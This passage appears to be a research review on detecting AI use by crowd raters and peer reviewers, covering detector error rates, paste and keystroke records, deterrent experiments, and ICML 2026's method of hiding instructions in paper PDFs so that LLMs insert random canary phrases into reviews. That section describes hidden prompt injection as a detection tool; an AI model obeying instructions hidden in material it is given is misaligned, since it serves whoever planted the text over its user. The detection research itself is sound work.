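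According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, Turnitin, which sells a detector, replied that it found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. Nearly all rationales are shorter than that, so the gap may still affect them. The paper also cites anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors may mistake autistic writing for AI writing.

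More recently, in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero on the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. It flagged almost none of the essays from the three years before ChatGPT. The researchers found no sign of a higher false-positive rate among international applicants or people who had taken an English test. This is good evidence that a current commercial detector can treat non-native writers fairly, at least when the essays are 250 to 500 words long and the writers are good enough at English to apply to a competitive programme.

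False-positive rates vary widely among free detectors. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 public detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, using the records of an editing company that employs one of the researchers. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, the rates ran from 0% for one detector to 100% for another. The study can't show whether the detectors are biased against non-native speakers, because it had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison, and a detector that flags everything just has a useless threshold. After native speakers corrected the manuscripts, one detector's false-positive rate fell from 17% to 8%, but another's rose from 20% to 27%, so an honest rater can't rely on good editing to avoid being falsely flagged.

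The 61% figure is out of date for the best commercial detectors, but there is much less evidence on how they perform on short rationales by non-native speakers. A researcher who has rationales that similar raters wrote before November 2022 can run the detector on those and count the false flags.

### Experienced readers

Some people are very good at recognising AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid freelancers to judge 300 articles, half of them AI-written. The majority vote of five readers who often used AI for writing was wrong on only one article, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or humanized.

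These readers looked for formulaic structure, vaguely optimistic endings, a lack of originality, and words that AI overuses, such as "crucial" and "testament". They also knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than AI does. Four readers with little experience of AI writing tended to believe that AI makes more, and to take any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of a machine. They caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing, although their average confidence was 4 out of 5.

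Even the experienced readers were much less reliable individually. One caught only 17% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-Pro, then a new model, and none of the humanized ones. Another wrongly flagged 9 of the 30 human articles in one batch. The near-perfect result required five people to read each whole article, at $2 per reader or $10 an article, so it doesn't show that one reviewer can judge a two-sentence rationale.

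Isley and colleagues asked five university admissions staff to rate how likely essays were to be AI-written, and the staff did moderately well. Their ratings would rank a random AI essay as more suspicious than a random human one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. (The study relied on GPTZero to decide which essays counted as AI, so the true figure may differ a little.) The staff also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the writing. A reviewer who checks raters' work for both quality and AI use may likewise let suspicion affect the quality score.

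### The estimate for ICLR 2026

In the most widely discussed use of a detector on expert judgements, Pangram's makers analysed the reviews for ICLR 2026. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that 15,899 reviews were fully AI-written and that more than half of all reviews showed some AI involvement. The conference allowed reviewers to use AI for spelling and grammar, but leaving the whole review to AI could breach its code of ethics.

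Pangram has an interest in such a result, but Emi also ran the detector on reviews from 2022 as a control. It classified none as fully AI-written and wrongly flagged about 1 in 1,000 as lightly AI-edited. False alarms on purely human text are therefore unlikely to explain much of the 21%. It is harder to say where heavy polishing ends and full AI writing begins.

Duarte and colleagues drew that line differently. In reviews of about 600 papers from the same conference, Pangram's detector classed 24% as AI-written, 32% as polished and 44% as human. Sem-Detect, which analyzes claims as well as wording, classed 5% as AI-written, 61% as polished and 34% as human. The 5% is probably too low, since Sem-Detect misses about a third of reviews by unfamiliar models. The 61% is probably too high, since it misclassifies many human reviews as polished. The true share of fully AI-written reviews may well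 lie between 5% and 24%, but there is no ground truth to confirm this.

Other studies have also found that the share has grown. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) trained a separate detector on ICLR reviews from 2021 and found more AI-written reviews each year from 2022 to 2025. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) lists earlier studies, including one that estimated the 2025 share at about 20%. It also lists a biomedical study in which detectors misclassified 83% of AI reviews as human, so estimates from weaker detectors could be far too low.

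Emi also found that AI-written reviews were longer and gave higher scores. He argues that if reviewers were only using AI to express their own opinions, the scores should be the same, so they must be leaving the judgement to AI too. That is plausible, though generous or hurried reviewers may be more likely to use AI.

ICLR used detectors only to decide which papers and reviews its senior reviewers should check. Because detectors can give false positives, it said it would act against a paper only if a person found concrete evidence, such as invented references. It also relied on the senior reviewers to identify bad reviews.

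### Records of how the rater worked

A web page can record a lot about how a rater produces a rationale. These records don't depend on the wording, so they can be used to detect AI text that reads as if a person wrote it.

**Completion time** is the easiest record to collect, because most survey software already keeps it. Very short times are convincing evidence, since nobody can read two long answers and write a considered rationale in eight seconds. Velutharambath and colleagues argue that very fast work is worth excluding whether or not AI was the cause. But completion time misses AI users who work slowly, and the suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's drone survey were, if anything, slower than the others. Timing reveals little about a rater beyond working speed, so collecting it intrudes little on privacy.

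Pasting is more direct evidence. The rating page can record, for example, that 60 words arrived at once and that the rater had copied the two answers being rated a moment earlier. Some honest raters also paste text that they wrote in a word processor or translated from their own writing, and a rationale made of excerpts from the source text often has to be pasted. A rater who uses AI can avoid leaving a paste record by retyping its answer from a phone. If the software saves the pasted text itself, it may capture something private that the rater pasted by accident. Saving only the length and time of the paste avoids this, but then researchers can't check where the text came from.

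**Keystrokes** can reveal retyping. People composing a text usually pause, delete and rephrase, while someone copying from another screen types steadily and changes little. This difference is hard to detect in a one-line rationale, and a rater who plans the sentence before typing will look like someone copying. Dictation software leaves hardly any keystrokes. Keystroke logs are also the most intrusive record, because they preserve words the rater chose to delete, and a person's typing rhythm can be distinctive enough to identify them across studies or hint at a disability.

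A page can detect when a rater **leaves the window**, but not where they went. A rater who leaves for 20 seconds on every item and returns with a finished paragraph is probably getting the text from somewhere else. But on some items, such as one about paracetamol, a conscientious rater should leave the window to look up the correct dose. This method also can't detect a chatbot used on a second device or in the browser's side panel. It is less intrusive than recording keystrokes, but it still gives an employer a log of when someone's attention wandered.

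Several records together are more convincing than any one alone. If a rater copies the item, leaves the page, and returns to paste a complete rationale 30 times, the pattern is hard to explain innocently. It is still not proof. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts and revision histories together with the writer's own explanation, which at least gives an honest rater some evidence to offer.

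### How much a flag proves

A flag from any of these signs proves less when AI use is rare. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the chance that a flag is correct is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If a method detects 90% of AI use and has a false-positive rate of 5%, 82% of its flags are correct when the base rate of AI use is 20%, but only 36% are correct when the base rate is 3%.

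When AI use is rare, lowering the false-positive rate improves the accuracy of flags much more than raising the detection rate. With a base rate of 3%, a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, only 36% of flags are correct. Raising the detection rate to 100% increases that share to 38%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.5% instead increases it to 85%.

A second sign can also help. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are unrelated, a rationale that shows both signs is AI-written 91% of the time, even at a base rate of 3%. But signs that depend on writing style tend to be wrong about the same people. In the TOEFL experiment, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 of the 91 essays. If their errors had been unrelated, the expected number would have been three at most.

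The same problem arises when a researcher looks at many rationales by one rater. Suppose each rater writes 20 rationales and the researcher accuses anyone who has five or more flagged. If each honest rationale has a 5% chance of being flagged, independent of the others, only about 1 in 390 honest raters would be accused. If 3% of raters use AI, and they use it for every rationale, 92% of accusations would be correct.

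Now suppose that one honest rater in ten writes in a style that the detector flags 41% of the time, and that it flags the other honest raters 1% of the time. The average false positive rate is still 5%, but nearly all the raters with that style reach five flags. Only 24% of accusations are then correct, a smaller share than with a single flag, even though the researcher has read 20 times as much text.

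Requiring 15 flags would spare almost everyone in this example, because the unlucky style triggers the detector less than half the time. It would not protect an honest rater whose style triggers the detector nine times in ten, who would collect as many flags as someone who uses AI for everything. Prose style doesn't affect whether a rater types or pastes, so a record of pasting could help to separate the two, unless the honest rater pastes in their own translations.

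## Controlled experiments with crowd workers

Researchers who know a detection method's error rates can correct for them and estimate how many people in a group use AI, even if the method is too unreliable to justify accusing any one rater. They can then randomly assign raters to groups that see different instructions or web pages, and compare AI use between the groups. In other experiments, researchers supply the AI help themselves and measure how it changes the ratings.

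### The first estimates, from 2023

Six months after the release of ChatGPT, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk $1 to condense the abstract of a medical research paper into about 100 words. The task came from a 2019 study, so they already had 128 summaries that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. They had ChatGPT write 320 more and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. The classifier was right 99% of the time in tests, or 97% when it had not seen the abstracts in training. GPTZero recognised only six of ten ChatGPT summaries.

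The classifier gives each summary a probability of being AI-written, so the estimated share of AI-written summaries depends on the cut-off the researchers choose. Of the 46 new summaries, 21 (46%) scored above 50% and 15 (33%) scored above 98%. These two shares are the source of the often-quoted range of 33 to 46%.

Keystroke records provided a partial check on the classifier's labels. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five human. Of the thirteen pasted summaries that shared very little text with the original abstract, it labelled ten AI-written. Both results are encouraging, but five typed summaries are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 40% of honest summaries would still label all five human about 8% of the time.

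The study's main limitation is its small sample of 46 summaries written by 44 workers. Sampling error alone puts the stricter estimate of 33% anywhere from 20% to 45%, and the looser one anywhere from 31% to 61%. The experiment showed that AI use was already common on one task on one platform, but it was too small to show much else.

### Correcting the count

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) repeated the task on Prolific in July 2023 with 168 workers and no instructions about AI. A retrained classifier flagged 33.3% of the summaries (95% confidence interval 25.9 to 40.1%). The version published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2025 reports 161 workers but gives the same estimates.

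The flagged share is not yet the share of AI use. Flags come from AI summaries that the classifier catches and from human summaries that it gets wrong:

flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate.

Solving for the true share gives the same correction that applies to survey admissions:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate).

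If the classifier detects 95% of AI-written summaries and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones, a flagged share of 33.3% implies a true share of (33.3 − 1) / (95 − 1), or 34.4%. Out of 1,000 summaries, 344 would then be AI-written. The classifier would flag about 327 of those and 6 or 7 of the 656 human-written ones, for a total of about 333.

The researchers got 35.4% (27.8 to 43.0%) when they estimated the error rates from their training data. A third method, which averaged the classifier's probabilities after adjusting them to match its accuracy, gave 35.2% (29.8 to 40.6%). The three estimates are close, but they all rely on the same classifier. GPTZero, a separate detector, flagged 28.5%.

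The correction depends on accurate error rates. The human summaries used for training came from Mechanical Turk workers in 2019, and Prolific workers in 2023 may write differently. If the classifier's false-positive rate on their writing were 10% instead of 1%, the true share would be 27%. This uncertainty matters far more when AI use is rare. Suppose a detector flags 8% of a study's rationales and catches 95% of AI ones. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the true share is 7.4%. With a rate of 5%, it is 3.3%, and with a rate of 8%, there may be no AI use.

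### Requests and hurdles

Three weeks later the team tested whether they could prevent AI use. They combined three instructions with three page designs to make nine versions of the task, then randomly divided 720 Prolific workers among them, about 80 to each.

In the basic instructions, the researchers said only that they would inspect some of the summaries. In an indirect request, they asked for human-generated responses in the worker's own words. In a direct request, they told workers not to use ChatGPT or other AI models and said they would be monitoring for it. Some workers saw the abstract as ordinary text, some saw it as an image, which they couldn't copy into a chatbot as text, and some had copying and pasting disabled.

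The researchers measured AI use in three ways. They averaged the classifier's adjusted probabilities. They also asked workers at the end whether they had used AI, promising that the answer would not affect payment. Finally, they counted two signs that would hardly ever appear in honest work. One was finishing faster than someone who reads 400 words a minute and types 80. The other was pasting in four blank lines that ChatGPT's website added to text copied in a certain way. These two signs miss most AI use. The table gives all three estimates, with intervals in brackets.

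| Request | Hurdle | Classifier | Workers' admissions | Near-certain signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 27.6% (21.0–34.6) | 15.8% (8.5–24.4) | 10.9% (4.9–18.3) |
| None | Image | 21.5% (16.0–27.4) | 10.4% (3.9–16.9) | 2.6% (0.0–6.5) |
| None | No pasting | 24.1% (18.3–30.4) | 4.9% (1.2–9.8) | 1.2% (0.0–3.7) |
| Indirect | None | 28.5% (21.7–35.8) | 13.2% (5.9–22.1) | 4.4% (0.0–10.3) |
| Indirect | Image | 19.8% (14.2–25.8) | 6.6% (1.3–12.0) | 5.3% (1.3–10.7) |
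| Indirect | No pasting | 19.3% (14.6–24.5) | 3.6% (0.0–8.3) | 2.4% (0.0–6.0) |
| Direct | None | 24.0% (18.6–29.6) | 3.0% (0.0–7.1) | 7.1% (3.0–12.1) |
| Direct | Image | 15.9% (11.9–20.3) | 6.6% (1.3–13.2) | 4.0% (0.0–9.2) |
| Direct | No pasting | 15.8% (11.8–20.4) | 9.1% (3.9–15.6) | 0.0% (0.0–0.0) |

By the classifier's estimate, a direct request combined with either hurdle cut AI use by a little over two fifths, from 27.6% to about 16%. No single measure reduced it nearly as much. Many of the intervals overlap, so the rows can't be ranked, but the researchers also pooled all nine groups to estimate each measure's effect separately. The direct request, the image and the block on pasting each reduced AI use significantly. The indirect request lowered it by two percentage points, which could easily be chance.

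This comparison assumes that the classifier catches AI text equally well in every group, which may not be true, because a worker who has just read a ban might reword ChatGPT's answer more thoroughly. If 28% of workers in each group used AI, but rewording cut the detection rate from 95% to 55%, the flagged share would fall from 27% to 16% even though just as many workers used AI.

The other two measures can help to rule this out, though each has a weakness of its own. A direct request gives AI users a reason to lie. When it was the only measure, admissions dropped from 15.8% to 3.0% while near-certain signs dropped only from 10.9% to 7.1%, so it may have taught workers to keep quiet more than to stop. Across the whole experiment, only 11 of the 31 workers with a near-certain sign admitted using AI. Blocking pasting, meanwhile, makes one of the two near-certain signs impossible, so the low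 figures in those rows prove little. (The interval of zero width is an artefact. With no cases among 80 workers, the true share could still be nearly 4%.)

The group that saw an image and received no request avoids both problems, since nobody had told these workers to avoid AI and they could still paste in an answer. In this group, near-certain signs of AI use fell from 10.9% to 2.6%, and admissions fell from 15.8% to 10.4%. The first drop is from roughly nine people to two, so the evidence is thin, but it is in the same direction as the classifier's results. Making AI more laborious to use probably did reduce its use in 2023.

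The hurdles may have reduced AI use by limiting the time it saved. In the published version, workers who admitted using AI finished 22% faster than the others, but the time saving was no longer statistically significant wherever a hurdle was in place. People who often used ChatGPT in daily life were about 19 percentage points more likely to use it for the task. Knowing that researchers were studying AI use among crowd workers made no detectable difference.

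### Good summaries that resemble one another

The summaries that the classifier labelled AI-written scored higher than the human ones on the only available measure of quality, which was how many of an abstract's key terms the summary kept. The researchers had marked these terms, such as the treatment and its outcome, in each abstract. AI summaries kept 40% of them and human summaries 31%. The difference was similar when the researchers identified AI users by their admissions instead. A client who checks only quality would therefore tend to reward the workers who used AI.

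AI summaries of the same abstract were also more alike than human ones, scoring 46% compared with 27% on a measure based on the longest sequence of words that two summaries share. The classifier may account for part of this difference, because it picks out summaries that resemble ChatGPT's. But Xu and Malkin found the same pattern in their drone survey, where they identified suspected AI users from pasting and admissions rather than wording. The suspected AI answers to one open question had an average similarity in meaning of 0.54, compared with 0.35 for the rest. The median suspected answer was 31 words long and covered four themes, while the median for the others was 12 words and one theme.

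As a side effect, workers who received the direct request kept 5.8% fewer of the key terms. This also held among summaries that the classifier labeled as human. The researchers suspect that honest workers avoided reusing phrases from the abstract after reading the ban. A similar ban in a rating study could discourage raters from quoting the item and so make honest rationales more generic.

### Newer tests of prevention

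Xu and Malkin tried a friendlier request in 2025. Before the survey, 50 Prolific participants saw an extra page explaining why the researchers wanted real people's opinions, and they had to "agree to complete this survey without AI assistance". None of them were suspected of using AI, compared with four of the 50 people in the comparison group. The result is promising but inconclusive, because all four cases would have been in the same group about 12% of the time even if the request had no effect. A study would need about 550 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 8% to 4%.

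They also blocked pasting for 51 workers on Mechanical Turk. In the comparison group there, their records and workers' admissions had suggested that 84% used AI. With pasting blocked, they estimated that at least 27% still did. Poor answers became a new problem, with 29% of responses nearly worthless. Examples included a bare "yes" to an open question and "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Seven workers sent no keystroke data at all, perhaps because they had switched off the script that blocked pasting. One worker's 72-word answer, which named Ada Lovelace as an ideal dinner guest, was almost certainly written by AI, judging by its style.

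Xu and Malkin therefore advise researchers to ask participants not to use AI but to leave pasting enabled, since pasting is the most useful sign of AI use. That is sensible on Mechanical Turk, but they didn't test blocking pasting on Prolific, where people may be more willing to write an answer themselves if they can't paste one.

**Do warnings backfire?** Velutharambath and colleagues note that a warning may give participants the idea of using AI, and *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* adds that it may make them suspicious of one another. The nine-group experiment doesn't support the first worry, because neither request clearly increased AI use. But neither that experiment nor Xu and Malkin's shows whether a warning works on its own. The direct request in the nine-group experiment combined a warning about monitoring with a plea, and Xu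 and Malkin combined their warning with a promise.

Warnings do not stop all AI use. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants in three studies that used deterrents. About 9% still submitted text they could not have typed themselves in the survey. The studies had no group without deterrents, so this figure does not show how many people the deterrents discouraged from using AI.

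*When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) tested a different deterrent, telling workers that a person would judge their work. In November 2024, 208 Prolific workers wrote captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 photographs and earned a $1 bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30%. Half were told that a college graduate would judge their captions, and half that ChatGPT would. Workers pasted text into 10% of captions when they expected a human judge and 20% when they expected ChatGPT. This suggests that telling raters a person will read their rationales may discourage AI use, and that having a model check their work may encourage it.

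The evidence is weaker than it first appears because 26 workers, who each pasted text in at least 18 of the 20 rounds, account for roughly three quarters or more of all the pasted captions. The difference between the groups therefore depends heavily on how those 26 happened to be divided.

Almog and colleagues also tried paying workers to be honest about using AI. When they asked whether workers had used a tool like ChatGPT, 13 said yes. They then offered $1 to anyone who correctly predicted whether detection software would label any of their captions AI-written, and 29 predicted that it would. Those 29 included half of the 26 heavy pasters, but also 13 workers who had never pasted anything. Some of those 13 may have retyped AI text, and others may have written their own captions but distrusted the detector.

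### From summaries to short rationales

The share of rationales that are AI-written now may differ from the third of summaries that were AI-written in 2023. The researchers chose summarising because it is hard work for people and easy for ChatGPT.

The best evidence on ordinary crowd work comes from a much more recent study, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). It matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly with the workers' 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. A language model then checked whether any chats during a submission were about that task. ChatGPT had supplied part of an answer in only 1.0% of submissions (0.7 to 1.3%). The rate showed no trend over more than three years, so the gap between 1% and a third probably has more to do with the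 task than with the date.

The 1% figure excludes polishing of a worker's own text and any use of chatbots other than ChatGPT, though about three quarters of the workers also used other chatbots. On the other hand, people who use ChatGPT every week are presumably more likely than average to use it for studies. Even if the true rate were three times as high, it would be only 3%.

An average across all kinds of studies can still hide a serious problem in a few of them. Of the 408 workers, 68% had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, and 21 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. In a rating project where 20 people share the items equally, one such worker could use AI for 5% of the ratings. The assistance also extended beyond writing. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, and 55% involved attitudes, preferences, evaluations or other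 personal responses. Sehgal and colleagues don't report how many of the 712,930 submissions were rating tasks, so the rate of AI use in rating work can't be calculated from their data.

The donated histories also show that workers underreport AI use. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11% of those asked directly said they had ever used AI to help complete a study. Others took part in a list experiment, in which people report how many statements on a list are true, but not which ones. This gave an estimate of 14%, which was not significantly higher. Yet about 63% of Prolific workers use ChatGPT weekly, and if 68% of those have used it for a study, the true figure would be at least 43%. That calculation is rough because the workers who donated their histories were experienced, with about 1,750 submissions each, and so had many chances to use AI at least once. But the gap is too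 large to dismiss, and promising anonymity evidently does little to close it.

Three sets of results from 2024 and 2025 give similar rates of apparent AI use in short written answers on Prolific. Xu and Malkin suspected 8% of participants of using AI when they made no request about it, the keystroke study found AI use by about 9% of participants despite deterrents, and workers who expected a human judge pasted text into 10% of their captions. All three rely on typing or pasting records, which are an imperfect measure of AI use. Still, about one in ten is a better starting guess than one in three for a study that asks Prolific workers for written rationales. Recent evidence points to a far higher rate on Mechanical Turk.

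The results on hurdles carry over less well. ChatGPT could not read images in July 2023 but gained that ability two months later, so a worker can now get around an image of the text with a screenshot. Blocking pasting still forces a worker to retype the AI's answer, but at 40 words a minute, a 100-word summary takes two and a half minutes and a 20-word rationale takes 30 seconds. Copying a label takes one click. A hurdle that reduced AI use in summarising by making it slower may therefore hardly affect a rater who only has to give a label and one sentence.

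### When raters see a model's labels

In the experiments so far, the researchers had to work out who was using AI, but Schroeder and colleagues knew because they provided the AI labels themselves. In their theme-labelling experiment, some raters saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, some saw the same text with a note that it came from AI, and some saw the suggested labels already highlighted on the page.

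The majority of raters chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when they saw no suggestions and 81 to 87% when they did, depending on how the suggestions were presented. Telling raters that the labels came from AI did not prevent this increase.

The suggestions didn't save time. Unaided raters took an average of 54 seconds per quote and aided raters took 66 to 79 seconds, although the aided raters had to answer an extra question about the suggestions. Aided raters felt more confident and said they understood the task better, but they failed the built-in comprehension questions about as often as unaided raters. Self-reported confidence is therefore a poor way to find raters who have thought for themselves.

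When raters copy one model's labels, they also distort the scores of other models. The researchers repeated the experiment with suggestions from Llama, an open model made by Meta. Llama's F1 score was 0.44 against unaided raters and 0.79 against raters who had seen its labels. When GPT-4's labels served as the correct answers, Llama scored 0.62, also higher than against unaided raters. Raters who secretly consult ChatGPT could thus raise the measured performance of a competitor's model.

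The experiment gave all raters the same suggestions without their asking. Raters who secretly consult their own chatbots will get somewhat different answers, so their labels should converge less. The task was also subjective, and agreement among unaided raters was only low to moderate, so many may have had no firm opinion to defend. Experts might resist the suggestions more, though the study did not test this. However, raters who seek out a chatbot's opinion may follow it more closely.

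### When raters read a model's reasons

A model's rationale can also change a rater's label, and *Arguments that Alter Minds* measured how much. The researchers selected the correct answer and one wrong answer to each of 100 everyday questions. For each answer, GPT-4o wrote one rationale arguing that it was plausible and another arguing that it was not. Prolific workers then rated each answer's plausibility from 1 to 5 after reading one or both rationales.

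The ratings without a rationale came from different raters in an earlier study, so the cleanest comparison is between the new groups. For questions about social situations, correct answers averaged 3.84 when the rationale argued for them and 2.72 when it argued against them. Wrong answers averaged 2.81 and 1.85, respectively. For general knowledge questions, the gaps were 0.6 points for correct answers and 0.9 for wrong ones. These were common-sense questions, which people can answer with little help from a machine.

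Compared with the earlier ratings, a favourable rationale raised ratings of wrong answers by nearly half a point. It also lowered ratings of correct answers, by 0.26 points for social questions and 0.44 for general knowledge. The researchers suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people wonder whether it is obvious. Alternatively, some correct answers may have received unusually high ratings in the first study by luck, and new raters would have scored them lower anyway. When raters read both rationales, correct answers still scored about 0.7 points lower than in the first study.

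The wording of a rater's request to a chatbot can therefore affect the label. A rater who leans towards the worse of two answers and asks why it is better will get a persuasive argument for keeping that choice, while one who asks what is wrong with the better answer may end up rejecting it. The researcher never sees which question the rater asked. Raters who must submit the label before the rationale box opens can't revise it in this way, but they can still consult the chatbot first.

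AI advice may also make raters less willing to admit uncertainty. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Prolific participants answered six questions and could decline any of them. Those who could consult an AI were less likely to decline, even when its advice was wrong and they stood to earn more by being accurate. Many rating forms let raters mark two answers as tied or say they can't tell. If raters who consult a chatbot use those options less, a study will record clear preferences on items where people had none.

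## Hidden instructions in the material under review

Researchers can add hidden text to the material that instructs AI models to use a particular phrase. A person does not see the text, but an AI model reads it and tends to follow the instruction. If a rater gives the material to a chatbot and submits its answer, the phrase will probably be in it. Honest raters can produce most other signs of AI use by accident, but they would almost never write this phrase by chance.

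The largest test of this method was in peer review at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026. The work resembles a rating study with expert raters, since reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 6 and justified the score in a review averaging about 3,500 characters. They were unpaid, but not all were volunteers in the usual sense. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues announced in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that submitting authors had to nominate one author per paper as a "reciprocal reviewer", who reviews other people's papers in return. These reviewers had their own paper at stake, unlike most volunteer raters.

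### Why the phrase is random

ICML adapted a method proposed in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). For each paper, a program draws a random phrase from a long list and hides an instruction in the PDF to include it in the review. When the review arrives, the program searches it for that phrase.

The researchers tried three kinds of phrase: an opening for the review (1,200 possible word combinations), a rare technical term (1,000 possibilities), and an invented citation that paired a surname with a year (109,989 possibilities). The citation worked best. When the researchers hid the instruction in white text, the models they tested included the citation in 98.6% of reviews on average. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

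If organisers simply chose a phrase that people seldom write, a reviewer who happened to like it could trigger a false flag on every paper. Its rarity in old reviews would not help that reviewer, and writing habits change anyway. A random draw solves both problems. An honest reviewer doesn't know which phrase the program drew, so if a review happens to contain *k* of the *N* phrases on the list, the chance of a false flag is

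*k* / *N*.

An honest review containing two of the 109,989 citations therefore has about a 1 in 55,000 chance of being falsely flagged. To cap this chance, the program ignores any review that contains too many phrases from the list.

Unlike any text detector, this calculation makes no assumption about how people write, so reviewers who write in a second language, or whose prose sounds like a chatbot's, are no more likely than others to be falsely flagged. Each paper also gets a new draw, so false flags don't accumulate against the same person.

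The list has to be long because human reviewers also use some of its terms. Reviews for ICLR 2021, written before ChatGPT, contained an average of 4.6 of the 1,000 technical terms, so a program that flagged every review containing the term drawn for it would wrongly flag about 0.46% of these reviews.

### Checking thousands of reviews at once

Even a tiny risk of wrongly flagging each review can add up over a whole conference. Rao and colleagues therefore control the family-wise error rate, the chance of wrongly flagging at least one review in the collection.

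The standard approach, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk equally among the reviews. For a total risk of 1% across 10,022 reviews, each review may have a risk of about one in a million. But a review that contains one citation from the list has a risk of 1 in 109,989, or about nine in a million, so the program could not flag any reviews under this correction.

Rao and colleagues noticed that this wastes most of the permitted risk, because the great majority of honest reviews contain no phrase from the list and so have no risk at all. Their program counts every match between any review and any phrase on the list. Each match has a 1 in *N* chance of involving the phrase drawn for that review, so

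chance of any false flag ≤ total matches / *N*.

The 10,022 reviews from ICLR 2021 contained about 320 matches with the citation list. Dividing that count by 109,989 gives a total risk of 0.3%, which is under the 1% limit, so the program can flag every review that contains its own citation.

If there are too many matches, the program discards the most common phrases and the reviews with the most matches until the total is low enough. It does this before it checks which phrases it drew, so that the choice of what to discard can't depend on which reviewers it would flag.

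The researchers tested this by mixing 100 AI-written reviews containing planted phrases into the real ones. When the phrases were citations, the program caught all 100 at a 1% limit, wrongly flagging nobody, and 92 at a stricter limit of 0.1%. It caught only 6 with the 1,200 openings and a 1% limit, because it had to discard so much.

### What ICML did

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes ICML's two policies on AI use. The conservative policy banned AI models at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use in tools such as spelling checkers. The permissive policy let reviewers use AI to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

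For 29% of the main-track papers, the authors insisted on the conservative policy, which banned AI use. Before reviewing began, 16% of reviewers said they preferred this policy, 34% preferred the permissive one and half would accept either. The organisers then gave each reviewer one policy for all their papers, and did not assign the conservative policy to anyone who preferred the permissive one. Reviewers who joined late had to follow the conservative policy. Reminders of the policy appeared beside every paper.

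The organisers then hid instructions in the PDFs telling LLMs to include two phrases, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. They drew the two phrases for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000 that they had built. The chance of drawing any given pair was less than one in ten billion. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models included the phrases more than 80% of the time.

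The program flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who were under the ban. A person checked each one, mainly to rule out cases where the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and mentioned it. This check matters because the calculation covers only chance matches, not matches by reviewers who had seen the phrases.

The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging any of the reviews under the ban at 0.0001. If nobody used AI, they would expect to make a false accusation at about one in 10,000 conferences of this size. A text detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is very good, would wrongly flag about 53 reviews at each such conference.

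ICML deleted the flagged reviews. It also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases. It rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because their reciprocal reviewers were among those caught. There were 398 such reviewers. The other 108 people caught were not reciprocal reviewers for any paper still under consideration, so no paper fell with them. (The first version of the announcement wrongly tied the 497 papers to all 506.)

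### How much AI use the flags represent

The 795 reviews were 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 that Kim and colleagues report were written under the ban. The announcement's figure of about 1% understates the rate because it is a share of all reviews, including those by people who were allowed to use AI. Kim and colleagues also report that 63% of reviewers were under the ban. That is about 11,000 people, so ICML caught between 4 and 5% of them.

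The same test flagged 2.9% of about 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy, and ICML took no action on those. People who wanted to use AI could choose the permissive policy, so the difference in rates doesn't show that the ban halved AI use.

All these figures are lower bounds. Models sometimes ignore the instruction, and reviewers may edit the phrases out without knowing what they are. A reviewer who asks a chatbot only to polish a finished review never gives it the paper, so the chatbot never receives the instruction. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method is easy to circumvent and may catch only some of the most careless use. Reviewers under the ban wrote nearly five reviews each on average, but only a tenth of those caught had over half their reviews flagged. If most of those caught had copied every review from a chatbot, and the phrases had appeared 80% of the time, most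 would have had over half flagged. This suggests that the method missed many copied reviews, that these reviewers used chatbots for only some of their reviews, or both.

Other measures give much higher rates. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of 732 reviewers who said they were under the ban admitted using AI, even though the organisers had excluded everyone they had caught from it. Fewer than 8% of those eligible completed the survey. Winners of the conference's top reviewing award were overrepresented, but weighting the answers to correct for this barely changed the result.

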